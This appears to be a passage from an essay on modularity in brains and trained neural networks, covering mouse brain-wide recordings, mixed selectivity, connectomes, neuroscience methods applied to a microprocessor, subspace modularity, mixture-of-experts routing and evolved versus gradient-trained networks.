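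In those networks, researchers draw a link between two regions when their activity rises and falls together, which can happen without a physical connection between them if a third region drives both. *Brain network similarity* cites fMRI work in which brains became less modular with age, but a change in correlated activity doesn't necessarily mean that any connections have disappeared. A high modularity score also doesn't show what the groups of regions do.

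### One decision across a mouse's brain

A more direct approach is to record neurons throughout the brain while an animal does one task, as the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, did with mice. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch was sometimes faint or absent, but it was more likely to appear on one side for many trials in a row, so a mouse could do better than chance by guessing that side. The mouse received a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The mice chose correctly 81 per cent of the time.

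*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The recordings covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, some of which mixed signals from several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 clearly separated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them from 201 regions.

| What the activity reflected | When | Where it appeared |
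|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | first 100 ms after it appeared | visual areas, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Direction of the choice | last 100 ms before the wheel moved | strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, weaker across much of the cortex |
| Reward or error | first 200 ms afterwards | nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | around and during the movement | 163 of 201 regions |

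Signals for the patch came closest to the traditional picture of specialised areas. They reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds, and the primary visual cortex after about 42. Some midbrain and hindbrain areas followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. With the other variables held constant, only 0.5 per cent of all neurons responded differently to left and right patches, compared with 4 per cent for left and right choices. Even in visual cortex the share was at most about 10 per cent, perhaps because many neurons there respond to parts of the screen where the patch did not appear.

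Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few systems handle such a task. But a region can carry a signal it does not need. The response to rewards, for example, moved in rhythm with the mouse's licking, so much of it probably reflected movement rather than success. Other experiments have silenced regions with decision signals and seen little change in behaviour, which could mean that the region wasn't needed or that others took over. The map shows that information about the decision spreads widely, but experiments that interfere with regions are needed to find out which ones contribute what.

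### Neurons that respond to combinations

Individual neurons are often no more specialised than the regions they belong to. Many respond to several task variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Mixed selectivity makes a neuron hard to label, but it can make a group of neurons more useful.

Suppose a monkey has to look left for red and right for green under one rule, and do the reverse under another. One neuron is active only under the second rule, and another only for green. A third neuron takes a weighted sum of their signals and should fire for "look right", which is correct when exactly one of the two is active. No choice of weights works, because each signal alone has to push the sum over the firing threshold, and both together then push it further over when it should stay below.

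Adding a neuron that fires only when both conditions hold solves the problem. With weights of 1 for the first two neurons and −2 for the new one, the sums for the four situations are 0, 1, 1 and 0. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "fire" and "don't fire". The two specialised neurons alone support 14 of them, and adding the mixed neuron makes all 16 possible. A neuron that only added the two signals would not help, because the mixing has to be nonlinear.

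Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this kind of mixing in 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, of monkeys. The monkeys had to memorise two pictures in order, then recognise or reproduce the sequence. The neurons' responses were diverse enough to support a very large number of such sortings. This diversity fell when the monkeys made mistakes, and the nonlinear part of the mixing accounted for the fall. This suggests that the monkeys were using the mixed signals, although the evidence is only a correlation. However, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in two areas involved in complex tasks, though there was more of it in the prefrontal area.

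Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the mouse recordings for a larger test in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysing 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. They measured how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, such as the side of the patch, the choice, whisker movement and licking, which gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. If neurons come in specialised types, these profiles should form clusters. They compared any clusters they found with those in random data that had the same averages and correlations.

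Within single regions, they found genuine clusters only in primary sensory areas. Across the whole cortex, clusters did appear, and they followed its large-scale anatomy. According to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, the part of the cortex a neuron came from could be identified from its responses with surprising accuracy. In every region, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could produce over 90 per cent of the possible ways to sort the task's situations. Whether the cortex looks modular therefore depends on scale, as Posani also concluded in a 2026 abstract.

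The evidence for generalist neurons also has limits. The model explained on average only 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, so a neuron might specialise in something that the eight variables didn't capture. The mice also did only one task. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations (*Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*).

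### What complete wiring diagrams have revealed

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to work out how the worm backs away from a touch, by killing candidate neurons with a laser and watching what the worm could no longer do. But nobody has been able to deduce the rest of the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone.

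One reason is that the diagram leaves out some signals. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Chemicals drifting between cells carried some signals outside the synapses, which are the contact points the diagram records.

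In 2024, the FlyWire project published a much larger wiring diagram, covering the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the brain with very simple model neurons. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and are needed for the fly to start feeding.

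Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) predicted neural activity in the fly's visual system. They built a network with the measured connections between 64 types of neuron, then trained it to detect motion by adjusting the unknown properties, such as the strength of each type of synapse. Neurons of the same type shared these properties, which kept the number of unknowns low. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the researchers hadn't trained it on any recordings of neural activity. In this case, the wiring and a good guess about the task were enough to predict what individual cells do.

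Wiring alone may not be enough, in general, to predict neural activity. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, simulated pairs of networks with identical connections but different properties in the individual neurons. They trained one network in each pair to do the same task as the other, and it often succeeded with quite different internal activity. Adding recordings from a small share of the neurons usually removed the ambiguity and let them predict the activity of the rest. Also in 2025, Stuart Berg and colleagues released the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 160,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord. Researchers can now follow pathways from the senses to the muscles and compare them between the sexes.

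### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

If an investigator studies a brain and finds no clear organisation, the brain may have none, or the methods may have missed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to separate these possibilities by applying the methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. Lazebnik's radio was also a device that engineers understood, but a microprocessor is more complicated.

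Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed its layers and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every switch perfectly. The chip has clear modules. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the rest. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

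They first removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games, and a few of these stopped just one. The chip has no part dedicated to a particular game. These transistors belong to general circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need at start-up and another didn't. But a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong and another that stopped only Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation, and a naive investigator might conclude that each was specific to its game.

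Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading:

- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neurons respond to a stimulus. None of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting brightness.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of brain regions, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
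- A statistical test of which areas influenced which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A program that summarised all the activity as six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing. It did not reveal how the chip carries out instructions.

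An analysis of the wiring did somewhat better, sorting transistors into groups, such as those that store information and those that control certain registers. These groups were not different kinds of transistor, since the chip has only one kind. The result also fell far short of the explanation an engineering student learns.

The experiment has limits as a model of neuroscience. The chip only started the games, and Jonas and Kording note that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. They also removed transistors one at a time, whereas strokes damage whole regions. Removing the console's entire graphics chip might have revealed a rough division of labour, though they doubt this would count as understanding. Brains also differ from processors in many ways, so the methods could work better on brains, but Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect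 this.

Still, the chip is modular by design and the methods didn't recover its modules, so this one case is enough to show that a system can be modular without being understood. If methods are likely to fail on modular and non-modular systems alike, their failure on a brain is almost no evidence about whether the brain is modular. Fodor's observation that psychologists had not explained reasoning is therefore weak evidence that reasoning lacks modules. The Donkey Kong transistor is also a reason for caution about inferring modules from patients such as C.K. and W.J. Their cases show that recognising faces and recognising other things depend on different tissue, but not that either piece of tissue exists for the task that depends on it.

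Failure to find modules is stronger evidence against them when the same method has found modules elsewhere. Posani and colleagues' test detected clusters in primary sensory areas and across the cortex as a whole, but not within most other regions. This is some evidence that those regions lack specialised types of neuron, at least for the variables in that task. Similarly, fMRI can separate the language network from its neighbours but has not separated syntax from meaning, which suggests that any division between those two is finer than a voxel or doesn't exist.

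## Modularity in trained neural networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and switch off any neuron, but they must decide which parts to test, because nobody divided the network into parts in advance. Some researchers look only at the weights and search for densely connected groups of neurons. Others start from something the network can do, such as adding two numbers, and search for the weights, neurons or patterns of joint activity that this ability depends on.

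### Groups in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented each network as dots (neurons) joined by lines (weights), and counted weights further from zero as stronger connections. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups so that little weight crossed between groups. Their score converts to a percentage, roughly the share of the weight attached to a group's neurons that leads out of the group. A lower percentage means a more modular network. As a baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided each shuffled network the same way.

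Their basic networks had four layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Connection costs may produce modules in evolution, so the researchers also pruned the networks, gradually deleting 90 per cent of the weights as training continued. In untrained networks, about 86 per cent of the connection weight led out of its group of neurons. In trained and pruned networks the figure was 74 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent in the shuffled versions. The gap was wider with dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. The figure was then 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled versions.

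Each of these trained networks was more modular than all 50 of its shuffled versions, so the effect is reliable, but most of the weight still crosses between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In ResNet-50, a large network for recognising photographs, the two figures were close, at 34.4 and 34.9 per cent.

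The groups appeared only when a network learned something. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many to memorise, and the groups were no clearer than in shuffled versions of the networks. With 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label and became more modular than their shuffled versions. Random labels have no parts for separate groups of neurons to handle, so these groups can't reflect a division in the task. The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved on an indivisible problem formed groups similarly.

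A task with separate parts can still affect how modular a network becomes. When the images showed two different digits side by side and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, the figures were 70.5 per cent for trained networks and 76.5 per cent for shuffled ones. When both halves showed the same digit, so that either half was enough, the figures were 74.4 and 75.3 per cent. Penalties on the weights had less predictable effects. A penalty on their absolute size favours the modular design in the simple two-channel example, but it made the digit networks far less modular than their shuffled versions. The same penalty made networks more modular than their shuffled versions when the task was to compute 512 polynomials of the same two numbers.

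*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found some evidence that such groups are specialised, using automated measures of how much each group mattered and whether its neurons responded to similar things. But Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks showed little specialisation unless almost all the connections between their groups were missing. The networks discussed here have far more connections between groups, so their weights are a weak guide to how the work is divided.

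### Masks that isolate one ability

Neurons may also be the wrong units to group into modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that a neuron can merely pass along signals for several computations that use different weights, so they searched for modules among individual weights.

Their method freezes the weights of a trained network and gives each one a switch, which initially has a 0.9 probability of being on. The network then runs on a single subtask, such as the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication, while the switches turn on and off at random. Gradient descent raises the probabilities for weights that the subtask needs, and a penalty lowers the others. The weights whose probabilities end above one half form the mask for that subtask. Inverting the mask deletes only those weights.

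In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. It received one pair at a time, so a single adder could have served both. The researchers found a mask for each sum, then deleted those weights:

| Weights deleted | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
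| those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

A recurrent network separated the two sums even more cleanly. With the weights for a + b deleted, it got a + b right 2 per cent of the time and the other sum right 100 per cent of the time.

This is an excellent double dissociation by the usual standard, yet both parts do the same job. The network learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. So even a clean double dissociation may separate two copies of the same routine. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format, then send the answers to different places. The weights that carry the numbers also transform them, and nothing in ordinary training encourages the network to separate the two jobs.

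Networks trained to add or multiply the same two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations, used many of the same weights for both in their first and last layers and fewer in between. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, the simpler networks tended to add even when the input called for multiplication. The recurrent networks tended to produce invalid answers, which may mean that their two operations were more entangled. Comparing the experiments, the researchers concluded that weight sharing depends more on whether two tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same operation.

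The lack of reuse also limits what people can infer about a network. The researchers trained a network to translate every kind of command, such as "jump twice", into sequences of moves, then learned a mask from a set in which "jump" appeared only alone. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the weights needed for "walk twice" should also have handled "jump twice". But the masked network did badly on the missing combinations, and the mask had removed almost half of the last-layer weights for producing a jump. Someone who knew how the network handled "walk twice" would therefore have been wrong to assume that it handled "jump twice" the same way.

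### One network, many tasks

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks borrowed from experiments on animals, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, reporting the stronger of two stimuli, or remembering a direction through a delay. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied within each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. One network had about a dozen groups. Switching off one group mainly impaired performance on tasks that required an opposite response, while switching off another impaired decisions about one type of stimulus.

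Whether such groups formed depended mostly on the function each neuron applied to its summed input. Softplus turns any sum into a positive number, while tanh maps it to a number between −1 and 1. Most networks with softplus or a similar function had more than five groups. About 80 per cent of the networks with tanh or its positive-only variant had only two groups, the smallest number the method could return.

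In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 similar tasks and studied how the pattern of activity across the whole network changed over time. To remember a direction, for example, a network used a ring of nearly stable patterns, one for each direction. Once the stimulus disappeared, activity settled at a point on the ring and stayed there. When the researchers gradually changed the instruction from one memory task to another, the ring shifted smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks used the same mechanism.

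Two computations interfere less if their activity patterns are at right angles. With two neurons, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the second requires a negative activity. If activities can't be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when they use different neurons, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Softplus neurons, whose activity is never negative, therefore tend to form separate groups. Tanh neurons can have negative activity, so the same neurons can take part in two computations and still keep them apart. Driscoll and colleagues found evidence of similar clusters in tanh networks, but those clusters were not aligned with individual neurons.

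These networks reused mechanisms across tasks, even when the researchers made them almost ten times larger and removed the noise. The 15 tasks shared their output neurons and most of their inputs, and Csordás and colleagues would expect networks to reuse mechanisms under those conditions, so the result may not contradict the example of the network that learned addition twice. The brain may reuse mechanisms too. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes monkeys whose brains used the same patterns of joint activity in several related tasks.

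The ring is also a better explanation than a list of important neurons, because it describes how the network stores a direction. Driscoll and colleagues found that one group of neurons helped turn the stored direction into a response. Switching off this group disrupted the relevant patterns when the network had to respond after a delay, but not while it was receiving the stimulus, and performance fell only on tasks with delayed responses.

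### Modules spread across every neuron

If tanh networks have modules that don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find and test them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define modularity at three levels, each looser than the one before:

1. Two functions use separate sets of neurons.
2. They use separate subspaces after a rotation. A subspace is a set of directions in the neurons' joint activity.
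3. They use separate subspaces after any reversible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

In the earlier two-channel example, the modular design, with x in one channel and y in the other, meets all three definitions. The mixed design meets only the second and third, because a rotation recovers x and y. If two neurons carry x and x + y, no rotation puts x and y on separate axes, because their directions aren't at right angles. Subtracting the first neuron's activity from the second's still recovers y, so this design meets only the third definition. The limit on stretching matters because recovering y from neurons that carry x and x + 0.001y would mean multiplying a tiny difference by 1,000, along with any noise in it.

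To find the map, the researchers record the network's activity while it performs tasks A and B. The map turns each pattern of activity into a new list of numbers, divided into a block for A, a block for B and a remainder. Gradient descent trains the map together with two simple readouts, one to produce the correct answers for A from A's block alone and the other to do the same for B from B's block. The researchers periodically check how selectively the blocks affect the two tasks, and they keep the best version.

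The researchers then test the map by ablation, because an answer can be readable from a block even if the network doesn't use it. At every time step, they convert the network's activity into blocks, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neural activity and let the network continue.

The result is scored with a dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that is negative. In one set of tanh networks, the task was to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and accuracy was 87 per cent for both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 51 per cent for motion and 84 for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 56 per cent for colour and 85 for motion. The smaller intended drop was 31 points and the larger side effect was nearly 4, so the index was about 0.28. Guessing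 would be right half the time, so even reducing both judgements to chance with no side effects would score only 0.37, which makes 0.28 high for this task. Neither separate neurons nor rotations gave an index much above zero.

The researchers also trained networks on 11 of the tasks from Yang's experiments. They tried to separate giving the opposite response from reporting the stronger of two stimuli, which have no obvious computation in common:

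| What has to be separate | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| subspaces after a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 per cent of neurons varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. A more careful search for separate neurons in the tanh network raised its index only to 0.08. The 0.47 is the best result from several subspace sizes and limits on stretching, so it may be slightly too high. The search also fell short for the softplus network, whose linear score should have been at least 0.73 because every rotation is a permitted linear map.

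### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to networks that other researchers had trained on images and text. For images, they tried to separate content, such as a cat on a sofa, from style, such as the colours and brushwork of a painting. They combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles, then trained a map to place pictures of the same scene close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in another.

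They tested the map on 10,000 new pictures by looking up each picture's nearest neighbours. In a network called Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, while neighbours in the content subspace showed the same scene about five times as often as those in the style subspace. With a rotation, the ratios were about 7 and 2.6. With separate neurons, they were close to 1, the value that indicates no separation. Most of the other image networks gave similar results, but the ResNet family did not separate style well at any level.

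For language models, they trained a linear map to separate meaning from grammar, using sentences paired with paraphrases and with unrelated sentences of the same grammatical form. In Pythia 410M, a small model, the meaning subspace was only about 6 per cent as good as the grammar subspace at finding a sentence with matching grammar. The grammar subspace still carried some meaning, as it was about a third as good as the meaning subspace at finding a paraphrase. In GPT-2 XL, a somewhat larger model, the linear map gave a useful separation, but dividing the neurons into two sets did not.

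These results may help explain why brain scans have failed to separate syntax from word meaning. Two functions can use the same neurons, and therefore the same voxels, but occupy different subspaces. Saha and colleagues found that the meaning subspace predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the grammar subspace did, though the model's full activity predicted it best. Neither the image tests nor the language tests involved ablation, so they show that content and style, or grammar and meaning, can be read separately from a network's activity, but not that the network uses them separately.

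The same researchers found that a network may barely use information that is easy to read from its activity. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction in the joint activity predicted the strength of the motion fairly accurately, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Does a subspace count as a module?

Saha and colleagues tested in several ways whether their search was flexible enough to find two subspaces in anything. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the real answers gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. Reporting the stronger of two stimuli and doing the same after a delay require the same comparison, so the search should not separate them, and the best index for that pair was 0.05 in softplus networks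 and 0 in tanh networks. In the image network, random labels for content and style gave almost no separation.

For the recurrent networks, these controls and the ablations are good evidence that the subspaces are real. The evidence for language models is weaker, because the controls used recurrent and image networks. Paraphrases also often share words, so a subspace could group them by vocabulary rather than meaning. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model with random weights. If grammar and meaning separated equally well there, the separation would come from the sentences, not from what the model had learned. Researchers would also need to remove each subspace from the trained model and check whether the model lost one ability and kept the other.

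Requiring modules to consist of whole neurons would be arbitrary in a purely linear network, because rotating the channels does not change what the network does. Neurons that each apply softplus or tanh to their own input are less interchangeable. But the ablations in the recurrent networks accounted for this, because the altered activity passed through those functions at every later step. If a module is a part that does one job and can be changed without disturbing others, the subspaces in the tanh networks are at least approximately modules.

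However, they qualify only for the pair of tasks that the researchers chose. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and each pair gets its own map, so the subspace for one task may differ from pair to pair. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more than two functions at once. Removing the remainder from the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy on both judgements to about 72 per cent, so neither block is sufficient alone. Because researchers must specify the two functions in advance, the search can confirm a division that someone has already thought of but can't discover an unexpected one.

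People can draw similarly limited inferences from a subspace. They can predict the effect of removing it, which is useful in software, where anyone with the map can remove it. The effect of deleting a neuron is harder to predict, since one neuron may contribute to both tasks. The map also doesn't explain how the network compares two stimuli, whereas the ring helps to explain how it remembers a direction. A more demanding test would be to define a subspace using one pair of tasks, then predict which other tasks its removal will harm. If the subspace supports comparison in general, removing it should harm every task that involves comparing stimuli and no others.

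### Experts that specialise in unrelated things

Some language models are built with a modular structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs. The model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token, which takes much less computation than using all 32.

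Mixtral was an early model of this kind, and its developers were surprised to find no clear link between a text's topic, such as medicine or mathematics, and the experts it went to. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts do specialise, but in collections of narrow and mostly unrelated things.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single narrow speciality, and into about 16.6 groups if they were a random assortment. They fell into an average of 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in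 the last layer of a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B. One expert handled herbs and spices as well as instructions in the C programming language.

A broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups, so experts with a figure above 1 could still have coherent specialities. But 11 is much closer to random than to a single subject, so the experts seem more like the clerks in the two-room office, who sit in separate rooms but take a mixture of letters.

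Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. First, unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, much as superposition lets features share neurons. Second, training usually rewards the router for using all the experts equally. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can do this only by spreading each subject across many experts.

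The mixture is still partly predictable. One language model summarised what activated each expert, and another used the summary to predict whether the expert would be active in new passages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always predicting "active" would score 0.26, and predictions based on a list of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34.

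Other researchers have found experts that matter especially for one domain. Bandarkar and colleagues (2026) found experts in multilingual models that respond more to particular languages. Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) could turn a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off by disabling a small set of experts. Lasby and colleagues (2026) pruned half of a model's experts, and the model kept most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert can be important for Spanish even if Spanish is a small part of what it does. A double dissociation between Spanish and the model's other abilities would be stronger evidence that a set of experts is a module for Spanish.

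## Evolution and gradient descent compared on the same problems

Conclusions about organisms apply to neural networks only if evolution and gradient descent produce modular or tangled designs for the same reasons. Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, writes that no well-developed theory predicts essential differences between the circuits of organisms and those of machine learning, so researchers have to compare them case by case.

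### How the two searches differ

Mutation changes a few things at a time, while gradient descent changes every weight at once. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) describes an experiment in which each of a small network's 448 weights had a 1 per cent chance of mutating, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in four or five weights. A change that helps only if twenty other weights change too has almost no chance of spreading this way, but gradient descent can make all of the changes together. Evolution should therefore favour parts that are useful on their own. This push towards modularity is probably weak, because a single mutation can also add a useful connection between two modules.

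The same genes guide the growth of both hands, so one mutation can change both. Growth should therefore favour reuse, which can work against modularity. For example, a mutation in a gene that is active in both the hand and the kidney can affect both. Gradient descent changes each weight directly, and nothing makes the weights for the left side of a picture match those for the right unless the network is designed to reuse weights. Convolutional networks are designed this way, and apply the same small set of weights all over a picture.

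Organisms face changing demands, while a network usually trains on one fixed measure of error. If the demands change one part at a time, organisms should end up more modular than networks. But a language model trains on text as varied as recipes, contracts and computer programs, so it has to do many things under one measure of error. Its situation resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulations, in which modules evolved because different parts of a body had different jobs.

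Connections in a brain also take energy and material to build and maintain, while standard training does not penalize extra connections in an artificial network. This difference should make brains more modular than artificial networks, unless a programmer adds a similar penalty to training.

Finally, evolution works on a population whose members exchange genes, while training usually follows a single network. Recombination keeps pairing each gene with new partners, so a gene that works well with many partners spreads more easily than one that needs a particular partner. Dropout may have a similar effect because it makes each neuron work with changing partners. This could help explain why Filan and colleagues found clearer groups in networks trained with dropout. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues suggest that even a single untrained network contains many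 possible solutions to a problem, which compete for limited resources until the fittest prevail. Population size also matters. Frank expects bacteria to have more finely pruned circuits than animals, partly because their populations are larger, which makes chance less likely to outweigh weak selection.

Most of these differences should make natural organisms more modular than trained networks. But the genetic algorithms that produced Thompson's chip and Robby involved no growing bodies, changing goals or wiring costs. In those respects they were closer to ordinary neural network training than to natural evolution.

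### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. Its evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated and recombined the neural networks that had drawn them. Users could publish their pictures for others to continue breeding. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

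Each network draws its picture one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Recording one neuron's activity at every pixel gives another picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

Such a network can draw a symmetrical face in two ways. It can calculate x² early and build the face from that, so whatever it draws at x = 0.5 also appears at x = −0.5. Or it can work out the two halves separately and make them match. The faces may be identical, but adjusting a later weight in the first network changes both halves in the same way, while adjusting one in the second usually makes them differ.

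Kumar and colleagues chose pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. Gradient descent failed on the skull network's original, irregular wiring, so they rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave each layered network new random weights and trained it to match its picture at all 65,536 pixels. The trained skull looked the same as the evolved one.

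The two networks looked very different inside. In the evolved skull network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth or the eyes. In the trained network, symmetry didn't appear until the last layer, and the earlier layers were full of fine, irregular patterns.

The researchers then swept individual weights, gradually changing one while holding the others fixed and redrawing the picture at each setting. One weight in the evolved skull network controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. One weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. When a weight in these networks changed the size of the apple, it also changed the stem.

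Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks "fractured" because the networks split things that belong together, such as the two halves of the skull, and "entangled" because they join things that could vary separately, such as the apple's size and its stem. The network that learned addition twice was fractured in the same sense, although its two adders were fairly separate. On Woodward's account of explanation, the evolved networks are easier to understand because changing a weight has an effect that people can describe. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ when someone intervenes.

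The trained networks might have been orderly in a way that single neurons and weights don't reveal, like the tanh networks Saha and colleagues studied. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the skull network's activity along its main directions of variation, which made it look only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, and the evolved skull still changed meaningfully while the trained one still became distorted. The random directions are a good test of symmetry, because any mixture of symmetrical patterns is also symmetrical. They are a weaker test of whether the parts are separate, because a random direction would usually disturb several parts at once even if each had its own subspace.

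### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison covers three pictures, all successes chosen from the thousands that people had bred on a website. The people choosing parents probably liked symmetry, and may have favoured pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways. A network trained on one picture of a skull gets no information that a mouth can open. The experiment therefore compares gradient descent towards a fixed picture with evolution guided by human taste, and several conditions differ between the two.

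The skull's ancestry suggests that one of these conditions matters a lot. Symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), which used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no people guiding the search. The resulting networks had noticeably more neurons and connections than the originals. Larger networks aren't necessarily fractured, but this is evidence that evolution alone didn't produce the tidy skull.

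Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned one general method of adding or separate methods that all work, and we can't tell which from its correct answers alone.

Two later papers show that gradient descent can produce tidier networks for the same pictures. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer that did nearly the same thing, removed one of each pair, retrained the network, and repeated the process. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left neurons with clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three other pruning methods that left the same number of weights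 didn't produce this result. The tidy features also depended on using the right number of layers for each picture, and they disappeared when one network had to draw three pictures. This suggests that more varied data alone may not unify a network.

Do and colleagues scored the networks by slightly changing each remaining weight and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the share of weights for which it did. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also count, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone can control the mouth and the eyes separately.

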